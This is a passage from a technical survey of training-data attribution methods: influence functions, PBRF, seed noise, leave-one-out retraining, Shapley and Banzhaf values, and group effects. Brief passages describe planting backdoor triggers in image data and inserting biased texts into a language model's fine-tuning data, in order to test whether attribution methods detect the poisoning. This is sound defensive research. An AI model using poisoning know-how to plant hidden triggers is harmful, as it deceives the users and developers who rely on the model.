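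Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and so are not necessarily fragile. Their evidence is stronger for this accuracy than for the usefulness of the PBRF. Influence functions are derived as a first-order approximation to the PBRF, so a high correlation between the two mainly confirms that the approximation works. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective tailored to influence functions. The definition of the PBRF also includes the damping constant, so two researchers who choose different constants are estimating different quantities and may both be right.

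To show that the PBRF is useful, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images. They ranked the images by self-influence and found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the list. Influence functions did similarly well, but the only baseline was checking images at random.

### Further training as a standard

Another way to deal with unfinished training is to continue it twice from the trained model, once on all the data and once without the example. Taking the difference between the two results removes the effect of the extra training. Bae and colleagues tried this on four datasets and found that the difference had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 with influence estimates, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single continued run and 0.71 to 0.88 for the PBRF.

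Wei and colleagues developed this into a standard for people who have the training data and the final model but cannot repeat the original run. Someone who downloads a published model is often in this position. They define the score of an example z for a query q as

score of z on q = average of [L(q, θ₋) − L(q, θ₊)]

where θ₊ are the parameters after further training on all the data and θ₋ the parameters after the same further training without z. The average is over random orders of the data. The score measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, and makes no attempt to reconstruct what the example contributed to the original training.

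Further training needs no special objective, but its result depends on how long it lasts. The earlier examples P and Q illustrate this. P has a gradient of 10 in a direction with curvature 100, Q has a gradient of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, and the query depends equally on both directions. Suppose the model starts at its minimum and trains further in small steps. Leaving out the factor 1/n, the predicted effects of removal are:

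| Total of all step sizes | Effect of removing P | Effect of removing Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The gradient dot product and the influence function can both be right about the same model, but for different amounts of further training. After very little of it, P matters almost ten times as much as Q, as the dot product predicts, but after a lot, Q matters ten times as much as P, as the influence function predicts.

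Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, averaged the results over 100 random orders of the data, and used cosine similarity to compare them with scores from eight gradient-based methods. Dot products often matched well at first, but the match got worse with further training. The match worsened less for influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradient, but it was never as close as the best match from dot products.

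All the methods matched much less well on the images and reviews. Averaging over more orders improved the match in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20. Wei and colleagues do not settle how much further training to use, so the standard still depends on a choice that can change the ranking.

Longer training also creates a problem that averaging may not solve. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can drift when the weight of some examples changes slightly. The limit grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. In their experiments with BERT, a language model, and a ResNet image classifier, the actual distance also grew exponentially. Influence functions assume that the parameters change only slightly, so their extrapolation must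 eventually fail.

Schioppa and colleagues tested how long influence functions' predictions stay accurate as training continues. They reduced the weight of 32 training examples one at a time and continued training, with the same batches and random choices in every run. After each step, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 queries. For BERT, the correlation was high for the first few steps and then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and fell steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

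### Which uses need true removal

Someone debugging a finished classifier often needs to know only which training examples could change a wrong prediction with a small adjustment. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by finding the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, giving them the label that was correct for the query, and fine-tuning for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples did. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. Most of the original labels were correct, so the experiment shows that relabelling these examples can change the model's predictions, but not that the examples caused its mistakes.

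Steering also uses influence scores without removing any data. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (*Steering by Influence*, 2026) alter a language model's internal activations while it runs, to make a concept such as toxicity less prominent in its output. They give more weight to example texts with higher influence scores for the concept. They explicitly interpret those scores through the PBRF, so a text scores high if giving it more weight would strengthen the concept while changing the model's other predictions little. Their method outperformed earlier ones of the same type, and its success does not depend on what retraining without a text would do.

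Payment for a contribution to training, by contrast, depends on how good the model would have been without the data. Suppose separate participants supplied the two training examples for the model with parameters a and b, and the query is identical to the second example. Training from scratch without that example raises the query loss from 0 to 2. But the trained model fits the example perfectly, so the gradient of its loss is zero, and the influence function, the PBRF and further training all give the example a value of zero. The participant who supplied it would be paid nothing, even though the model needed it to fit the query. Networks that fit nearly all their training data are close to this case.

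Claims about deletion also require a comparison with a model trained without the data. The PBRF keeps predictions close to those of the trained model, including predictions the model learned from the record in question. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the record had no effect on the model, and adjusting the parameters by the influence estimate doesn't show that the model has forgotten the record.

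A developer may also debug a model by using influence scores to find suspicious examples, deleting them and training a new model. This assumes that the scores predict the effect of removing those examples, which they may not. The developer could test the assumption directly by retraining once without the whole selected set and once without a random set of the same size.

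## How random seeds and data order change the rankings

The same example can have different influence scores in networks trained on the same data with different seeds. If a developer deletes the examples ranked most harmful for one network and then trains with a new seed, those examples might not have harmed the new network.

### Comparing pairs of runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much the rankings change. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 MNIST images, and the letters A and B, using about 800 CoMNIST images. The two training runs in each pair differed only in their initial parameters, data order or batch size. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with both networks and compared the results.

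The table gives the average Spearman correlations for the digits. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings when only the initial parameters differed. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

| Method | Initial parameters | Data order | Batch size | Overlap of top tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
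| Ideal TracIn | 0.69 | 0.43 | – | 55% |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 55% |
| Representer point selection | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 62% |

Representer point selection scores a training example by its loss gradient at the network's output and the similarity between its last-layer features and the query's. Ideal TracIn depends much more on data order than checkpoint TracIn does, as the earlier example with two copies of the number 4 suggests.

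Leave-one-out retraining involves no approximation, so its low correlation means that removing the same image had different effects in different runs. On the letters, its correlations were below 0.02 and the overlap was 10% to 13%. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a reliable standard for judging other methods.

### Stable scores can be wrong

A ranking can be the same for every seed without measuring influence, as a ranking of images by brightness would be. K and Søgaard therefore also tested whether the methods could find poisoned data. They added a trigger pattern to 100 training images of 0s and labelled them as 1s, so that a network could learn to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. The poisoned images should be highly influential for test images with the same trigger. They poisoned the letters in the same way and averaged each method's scores over 20 networks.

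All the methods K and Søgaard tested found the poisoned digits, but only cosine similarity and the two versions of TracIn found the poisoned letters. Representer point selection, the most stable method on the digits, failed on the letters, as did gradient dot products. K and Søgaard call their three most stable methods, including cosine similarity, the worst at this task, but their detailed results show that cosine similarity succeeded on both datasets. Stability was therefore a poor guide to whether a method would succeed.

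### How many runs a removal effect requires

Suppose that removing an example raises the query loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher trains N models with the example and N without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.02 × √(2/N)

For the effect to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.0005, so

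N = 2 × (0.02/0.0005)² = 3,200

Measuring this effect takes 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it. Even then, the measured effect would fall below two standard errors about half the time. Exceeding that threshold in 80% of experiments would take about 6,500 runs of each kind. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own runs without it. At 3,200 runs each, measuring 1,000 such effects would take about 3.2 million runs.

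Using the same seeds for the runs with and without the example can reduce the noise. If the losses in paired runs have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed is 3,200 × (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 320. But small differences between runs can grow during training, so sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports seed noise for a language model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss across runs was 0.0082, compared with 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from just five runs, so the differences between them may be due to chance. At a standard deviation of 0.0082, detecting an effect of 0.001 by the two-standard-error rule would take about 540 runs with the data being valued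 and 540 without it. The effect of one passage among 200 million tokens is probably much smaller.

Losses on individual queries can vary more between training runs than the average loss does. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes CIFAR-10 networks whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point because of the seed alone. The paper attributes almost all of this variation to the limited size of the test set. The networks made different mistakes but would be about equally accurate on new images.

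### Averaging over models

K and Søgaard recommend averaging each example's scores over many networks. To test this, they computed averages from two separate sets of 20 networks and compared them. On the digits, the Spearman correlation for checkpoint TracIn was 0.94 with averaging, compared with 0.75 for scores from single networks. Averaging raised the correlation for leave-one-out retraining only from 0.05 to 0.13, and the correlation for influence functions stayed near zero.

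If each run gave the same underlying scores plus independent noise of a similar size, averaging 20 runs should raise a correlation of 0.05 to about 0.5. The much smaller rise suggests that the noise did not fit this assumption. A few runs with extreme scores may have dominated the averages. Influence functions are especially prone to this because dividing by a curvature near zero gives a very large score. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping changed these scores considerably.

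Averaging over models cannot correct an error they all share. Ilyas and colleagues retrained up to 20 networks for each set of images they removed, to reduce noise in the measured effects. They also tried selecting the images whose representations in a network were closest to the query's. Averaging these distances between representations over 1,000 networks was not noticeably better than using one network.

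Scores for groups of examples can be more stable than scores for individual ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compares scores across seeds and checkpoints for tabular-data models trained on synthetic tasks. Grouping tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised the stability score from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. The paper calls the improvement modest and notes that two methods can each be stable while disagreeing about which tasks matter.

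Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far a training step on each text moved a Pythia model towards its final parameters. Literary texts were more effective at this early in training, and scientific and technical texts were more effective later. This pattern was broadly consistent across 18 training runs with different model sizes, initial parameters and data orders. This result concerns whole subject areas and progress towards the final parameters, so it does not show that rankings of individual texts for a query are stable.

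### How noise lowers the LDS

Retraining noise also makes valuation methods look less accurate than they are, because researchers usually compute the LDS from only a few seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues use a standard formula for the effect of measurement error on Pearson correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance given earlier, 3.43 for the median CIFAR-10 query. A method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.48 if each subset were trained with one seed, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with 20. Training on more subsets would not remove this bias.

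Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from the differences between seeds and subtract its variance, which requires at least two seeds per subset. They then convert the result to a Spearman correlation by assuming that the predictions and outputs are jointly normal, which was a good approximation in their tests. On one image task and two language tasks, this method reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with between a fifth and half as many retraining runs.

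The influence scores contain noise too, because they come from randomly trained models. Vary and colleagues could usually predict from two sets of scores how much averaging more sets would improve the LDS. They needed five sets for TRAK on CIFAR-10, where the scores were noisier. A researcher can use this prediction to decide whether training more models is worthwhile.

### Testing whether an effect exceeds the noise

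An average does not show how much an effect varies between runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat each trained network as a sample from a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data. The effect of removing an example is then also random, and they test whether its mean differs from zero.

The researchers used 150 training images from three digit classes and 500 training images from CIFAR-10, few enough to test every combination of training image and query. For each comparison, they trained ten networks with the training image and ten without it, and used the last five checkpoints of each. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true mean effect were zero. The table gives the averages for a two-layer convolutional network.

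| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, batch composition | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch composition | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Changing the initial parameters added more noise than changing the batches. The effects on the digits were consistent when only the batches changed. The effects were also less consistent in more complex models. With random batches, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining on the digits rose to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a fine-tuned vision transformer.

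These p-values are only a rough guide. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 suggest that the test's estimate of the noise is wrong. The test compares every network trained with the example to every network trained without it and treats them all as independent, but some share initial parameters and some are checkpoints from the same run.

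Cosine similarity gave consistent scores even where the measured effects were noisy, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfidence. In their main comparison, on the digits with varied initial parameters, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. But the spread of the scores did correlate with the spread of the measured effects for every gradient method except cosine similarity. A developer could therefore use the spread to look for pairs with a stable effect, even if the scores don't show how large that effect is. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on valuations only for such pairs, which were rare but present in most of their experiments.

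Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, build the hypothesis test into their definition of influence. They consider two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest, so the average gain is the same. A developer who retrains once would do better to remove the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second.

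Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily an observer could tell from a result, such as the query loss, whether training included the example. The observer can wrongly report a removal or miss a real one, and reducing one error rate increases the other. They argue that when training consists of many similar steps, this tradeoff approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A single number, the distance μ between the two means, then describes the influence. In the earlier calculation, a shift of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives μ = 0.05. An observer who wrongly reported a removal in 5% of cases where the example was kept would detect a real removal only about 5.5% of the time.

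Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it during a single run. After each epoch, it computes the dot product of the query's gradient with the gradient of a random batch that contains the example, then does the same for a batch that does not. It also trains a second network from different initial parameters and subtracts that network's values to remove trends common to both. After training, it measures how well the values from batches with the example can be told apart from the values from batches without it.

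The main network trains on the example throughout, so f-INE does not show what happens when the example is missing. It also measures variation between stages of one run, which may differ from variation between seeds.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 biased texts about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less relative to their average size. This second comparison may favour f-INE, because relative variation becomes very large when an average score is near zero. f-INE tends not to produce such scores because it reports the largest separation found at any threshold.

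### Training as sampling from a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose valuing data by its effect on the whole distribution of models that a training procedure can produce. Each run draws one model from this distribution. Removing an example can change the distribution's mean, variance or another feature.

Suppose a model trained on the full dataset outputs 3 for a query in half of the runs and 5 in the other half. Removing example M adds 1 to every output. Removing example V spreads the outputs further apart.

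| Example removed | Outputs after removal | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 or 6 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 1 or 7 | 0 | +8 | 2 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outputs must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here the average is the root mean square. A valuation based on the mean would give V a value of zero, although V makes the model much more predictable.

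Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. Removing a different example changed the mean most. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining without those examples had the expected effect.

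One experiment compared the measures by removing 20 random sets of examples from each of two datasets, training 50 networks without each set, and ranking the sets by their effects. On data about the strength of concrete, the sets' places in the mean and variance rankings differed by a total of 130. Two random rankings would differ by 133 on average, so the mean and variance rankings were almost unrelated. On MNIST the total was 106. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 networks has a typical error of about 20%. The mean and Wasserstein rankings were much closer, with totals of 27 and 32.

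The change in a distribution can be estimated without retraining:

1. Train several models on the full dataset with different seeds.
2. For each model, use unrolling or an influence function to estimate how its parameters would change without the example.
3. Apply the estimated changes and compute the query outputs.
4. Compare the mean, variance or Wasserstein distance before and after.

In tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, only unrolling predicted changes in variance well. They also report that distributional scores were better for choosing which training data to drop for vision transformers than scores computed by treating all the randomness as fixed.

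### Leave-one-out retraining as a noisy measurement

K and Søgaard reject leave-one-out retraining as a standard, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it is "not broken, just noisy", and that earlier tests used too few runs.

In a test with a small network trained on the concrete data, the correlation between the outputs predicted by unrolling and those from leave-one-out retraining was close to zero for individual runs. Averaging over seeds raised the correlation, which approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The models with and without the example used independent seeds, so the agreement did not depend on matching their training runs.

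This shows that the effect was real and that unrolling could predict it. The evidence for influence functions is less direct because the test used unrolling, but influence functions gave similar predictions on the same dataset. Noise between seeds doesn't explain all the earlier failures, since Bae and colleagues found disagreement even with the same initial parameters and batch order. Larger networks may need far more seeds, and no one has shown that averaging over seeds would make influence functions agree with retraining on those networks.

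### When unrolling approaches influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that unrolling approaches the influence function as training continues, without assuming that the loss has only one minimum. Let r be the estimated rate at which the parameters change as the example z loses weight. On average over random batches, each training step updates it to

new r = r − η × (Hr − ∇L(z, θ))

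This stops changing when Hr = ∇L(z, θ), which is the equation that an influence function solves.

In the toy model with examples 1, 2 and 6, the curvature is 1 and the gradient of the 6 at θ = 3 is −3. If θ stays at 3, r starts at 0 and each step has size 0.5, then r becomes −1.5, −2.25 and −2.625, approaching −3. Multiplying −3 by the example's weight of 1/3 gives a predicted change of −1, which matches the influence function's prediction. The true change is −1.5, so the theorem does not remove the extrapolation error that both methods share.

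The proof assumes stochastic gradient descent with independently chosen batches, and a run that approaches a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, r would generally grow without limit. There are six further conditions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Steps proportional to 1/t satisfy this.
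- The parameters and r stay bounded during training.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
- Any nonzero curvature at the minima stays above some fixed positive value.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly and at a uniform rate.

The fourth condition prevents an example from pushing the parameters indefinitely in a direction where the rest of the loss does not increase. Even when all the conditions hold, r can include a component in the flat directions. An influence function cannot recover this component because it depends on the history of the run. The component has no effect on a query whose output does not change in those directions. On the concrete data, the query gradients had only tiny components in the flat directions.

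On the same data, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller steps. However, the theorem describes a limit, and real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the theorem does not show how close the two methods will be for models that stop early.

A second theorem starts from a distribution in which parameters with a lower training loss are more probable. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss models, the influence function becomes the best small adjustment for turning models trained with an example into models trained without it. This requires, among other conditions, that the example have the same loss at all the best minima. If its loss differs between them, removing the example could shift training to a different minimum, and a small adjustment cannot reproduce that shift.

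### Valuing data for one model or for the training procedure

Whether seed noise is a problem depends on whether the valuation is for one particular model or for the average result of a training procedure. Suppose that across four seeds, removing example R changes the query loss by +0.04, −0.02, −0.03 and +0.01, while removing example S changes it by +0.01 every time. R is four times as helpful as S for the model trained with the first seed, but on average over the four seeds, R has no effect and S is helpful.

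Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome, and the variance of outcomes between seeds. A better valuation method can reduce only the first part. In the noise calculation above, even a perfect prediction of the average loss would typically miss a newly trained model's loss by 0.02, which is 20 times the effect of removing the example. Fixing every random choice, as MAGIC does, eliminates the variance between seeds.

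A test should match the kind of value that the scores estimate. In their study of arithmetic learning, Lee and colleagues computed scores for one training run and checked them by resuming training from a saved optimizer state with the same data order. Retraining with a new seed would have added variation that the scores were not meant to predict. The PBRF also concerns one trained model, but it does not repeat the run that produced that model.

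Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a particular answer needs values for that model. An example's effect on it may be real even if the effect would disappear with another seed. A developer choosing data for a future model needs values averaged over seeds, because the next run will probably use a different one. The developer may also want to know how an example affects variance across seeds, since an example that leaves average performance unchanged could still make a bad run less likely.

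If participants are paid according to scores from a single run, one of them could be rewarded for a lucky data order. Averaging over seeds reduces this problem, but if the difference between two participants' scores is smaller than its standard error, the scores do not justify paying them differently. Participants would also have to agree on which training settings the average covers, since K and Søgaard found that changing only the batch size could change the ranking of examples. Data Banzhaf, which averages over subsets of the data, aims to make rankings less sensitive to random variation between runs.

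## Duplicates, groups and participants

The measured effect of removing data that a model depends on can be zero, even if the measurement is precise, because other data may take its place. Suppose A and B hold identical data, and having either or both adds 1 unit to the model's performance, while C holds different data that adds 0.1. A, B and C could be single training examples or participants. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other remains. Removing C lowers performance by 0.1. Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining therefore gives A and B a value of 0 and ranks C first, although removing both A and B would lower performance by 1, ten times as much as removing C.

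The LOO values are correct for single removals. Dropping either A or B alone from the set of three doesn't reduce performance. But the values don't show that dropping A makes B indispensable, and they account for only 0.1 of the 1.1 units of performance.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Two alternatives from game theory measure how much performance a data item adds when it joins different subsets of the other data. The Shapley value averages this gain over every order in which the items could arrive. A adds 1 unit in the half of the orders where it arrives before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is 0.5. C adds 0.1 in every order, so its value is 0.1.

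The Banzhaf value of an item is the average amount it adds to every subset of the other items, with all subsets weighted equally. A adds 1 unit to the empty set, 0 to B alone, 1 to C alone, and 0 to B and C together, so its Banzhaf value is 0.5.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

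LOO uses only the subset that contains all the other data, so any substitute is always present. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, so medium-sized subsets, which are the most numerous, count most. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values often do not add up to the total performance.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the data, and a set of 20 items has more than a million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training examples as Data Shapley and estimated it from random orders. For each order, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Once the model performs about as well as one trained on the full dataset, they count all later contributions in that order as zero.

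### How the equal split rewards copying

The Shapley value divides the credit for identical data equally among everyone who supplies it. A participant can therefore claim a larger share by entering the same data under several names. The table shows what happens when A's owner adds copies of A, assuming the copies do not change the model's performance.

| Copies added | Shapley, A's owner | Shapley, B | Banzhaf, A's owner | Banzhaf, B |
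|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that this pattern holds whenever data have diminishing returns and copies add nothing. In one of their examples, a participant adds 3 units of performance alone, 2 on average when joining one other participant, and 1 when joining two. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 2. If it enters its data twice, its total rises to 7/3, because only the first of the two entries to join contributes, and fewer other participants are likely to be present at that point. As it enters more copies, its total approaches 3, the performance its data would add if nobody else took part.

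Under the Banzhaf value, an owner gains nothing from the first copy of their data, and further copies reduce their total. As the table shows, A's first copy still halves B's value. LOO also removes the incentive to copy one's own data, since a single copy reduces the value of both versions to zero. But a rival who obtains a copy can also reduce the original owner's value to zero.

Real copies can change the model because they give the same examples more weight in the training loss. Near-copies would be harder to detect than exact ones.

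### Experiments on single examples

Ghorbani and Zou compared Data Shapley with LOO on three small training sets that contained wrong labels, checking the examples with the lowest values first. Data Shapley needed the fewest checks to find the wrong labels in all three. LOO worked reasonably well for a logistic regression on flower images, but about as poorly as random checking for a spam filter and a small network that classified clothing. LOO may have done poorly partly because they computed the values on 1,000 held-out examples. Accuracy on that many examples changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so removing one training example may not change it.

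In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) tested how seed noise affects the values. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.001 for LOO, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. LOO ranks two examples by comparing two retrained models, so noise in either one can reverse their order. The Shapley value gives heavy weight to the few very small and very large subsets, so noise in their results matters more. Wang and Jia estimate Banzhaf values with much the same comparison as Feldman and Zhang, but use random subsets that include each example with probability one half.

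Banzhaf values' greater stability did not always make them better at finding mislabeled examples. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. They scored the results by F1, which here is roughly the share of flagged examples with wrong labels. Random flagging would score about 0.10. Averaged over the datasets, LOO scored 0.12, Banzhaf values 0.33 and Shapley values 0.35. Banzhaf values did best on six datasets and Shapley values on three. Banzhaf values were more consistently useful for setting how often training draws each example. The resulting models were the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on 11 of the 13 datasets, though often by small margins.

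Later work is less favourable to choosing data by any such list of values. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the examples with the highest Shapley values can be no more useful than a random selection, and may be duplicates or all come from one class. A, B and C show how this happens. Shapley values rank A and B first, which is right for choosing one item, since either is the best. But A and B together are worth only 1, while C with either of them is worth 1.1. LOO wrongly picks C when choosing one item but finds the best pair when choosing two. The ranking A, C, B would be right in both cases, but it requires different values for A and B, and the Shapley value always gives identical data equal values.

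Tian and colleagues propose calculating Shapley values separately for each held-out example. Their selection method then gives less credit to data that help with the same held-out examples as data already selected, so once A is in the set, a second copy of A would count for less than C.

### Why single scores do not add up

Estimating a group's effect by adding up its members' scores has the same problem. If we add a second copy of (3, 3) to the earlier regression through the points (1, 4), (1, 0) and (3, 3), the fitted slope θ is 22/20 = 1.1. Removing one copy raises θ by only 0.082, because the other copy still keeps the slope low, while removing both raises it by 0.9.

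| Estimate for the two copies | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Sum of the influence estimates | +0.09 |
| Sum of the true single effects | +0.16 |
| True effect of removing both | +0.90 |

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the general rule for linear regression. If there are c copies of an example, each with leverage h, then

effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

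With c = 2 and h = 0.45, the ratio is 11. With h = 0.001, it would be 2.002, and the sum of the single effects would be almost exact. The sum is inaccurate when the copies together supply most of the information about some direction, which is also when removing them all has the largest effect.

In the logistic regression tests on real data described earlier, summed influence estimates were often too small but ranked the groups well. Koh and colleagues had tried to make these tests difficult by building 1,700 groups per dataset from examples that, for instance, shared a feature value, formed a cluster or strongly influenced the same query. The ranking can still fail, even when each group consists of copies of a single example, because the size of the underestimate depends on how much similar data would remain after a group is removed.

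The estimates were not consistently too small for groups whose removal lowered the query loss. A different toy model, which outputs the mean of its training examples, shows why. Suppose the examples are 0, 3 and 3, and the query is 1. The output is 2 and the query loss is 0.5. Removing one 3 moves the output to 1.5 and lowers the loss by 0.375. Adding the separate effects of removing each 3 predicts a drop of 0.75, more than the entire loss. But removing both 3s moves the output to 0, which is as far below the query as 2 was above it, so the loss stays at 0.5.

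Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by including the curvature of the query loss:

group effect ≈ sum of influence estimates + ½ × δᵀH_q δ

where δ is the sum of the estimated parameter changes and H_q is the Hessian of the query loss. The extra term can be split into one contribution for each pair of examples. It is positive for pairs that move the query loss in similar ways, such as near-duplicates with the same label, and can be negative for similar inputs with different labels. In the toy model, the ordinary estimate is −0.67 and the extra term is +0.22, so the corrected estimate is −0.44. The true effect is 0. The remaining error arises because influence functions predict a parameter change of −0.67 instead of −2.

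This correction therefore does not solve the problem of the two copies of (3, 3). An earlier method by Basu, You and Feizi corrects the parameter change instead, but it gave unstable results when Heo and colleagues tested it. They compared several methods with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples. Their own method had the highest Spearman correlation in every case, up to 0.67 higher than that of summed influence estimates.

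They also used the method to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The method picks examples one at a time and lowers the scores of candidates similar to those already chosen. The table gives the average score on seven tasks and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| How the examples were chosen | Seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
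| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest influence estimates | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| LESS, based on gradient similarity | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| Influence with the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The second and last rows differ only in the interaction term, so redundancy explains most of the poor result for ordinary influence estimates. Summing the scores of similar examples usually understates the harm of removing them together and overstates the benefit of adding them together. In a smaller test on digit images, choosing a few hundred examples by their influence estimates left out most of the classes.

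### The most influential set

To find out whether a conclusion depends on a handful of examples, researchers need the set of k examples whose removal changes the result most. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 among 1,000 examples, too many to check, so they usually take the k examples with the highest individual scores.

Hu and colleagues proved that this shortcut can fail in linear regression even when every individual score is exact. One cause is amplification, where a cluster of examples with small individual effects can have the largest joint effect, as with the copies of (3, 3). The other is cancellation, where removing either of two examples alone may raise a prediction, but removing the second after the first lowers it.

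An adaptive search removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. It can avoid cancellation because it measures the second example's effect after removing the first. Hu and colleagues proved that it finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if the most influential single example belongs to that pair.

The adaptive search cannot correct a bad first choice. If it is used to find the pair with the largest combined removal effect in the opening example, it removes C first, because only C has a nonzero effect when removed alone. A and B still have effects of zero, so it then removes either one, for a total effect of 0.1. The correct pair is A and B, which have a combined effect of 1.

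In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the adaptive search still found sets that were more influential on average than the one-pass method's, at every set size. They tested a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. The adaptive search requires refitting the model after every removal, and for the neural network they trained five models each time to average out differences between random seeds.

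### Participants as groups

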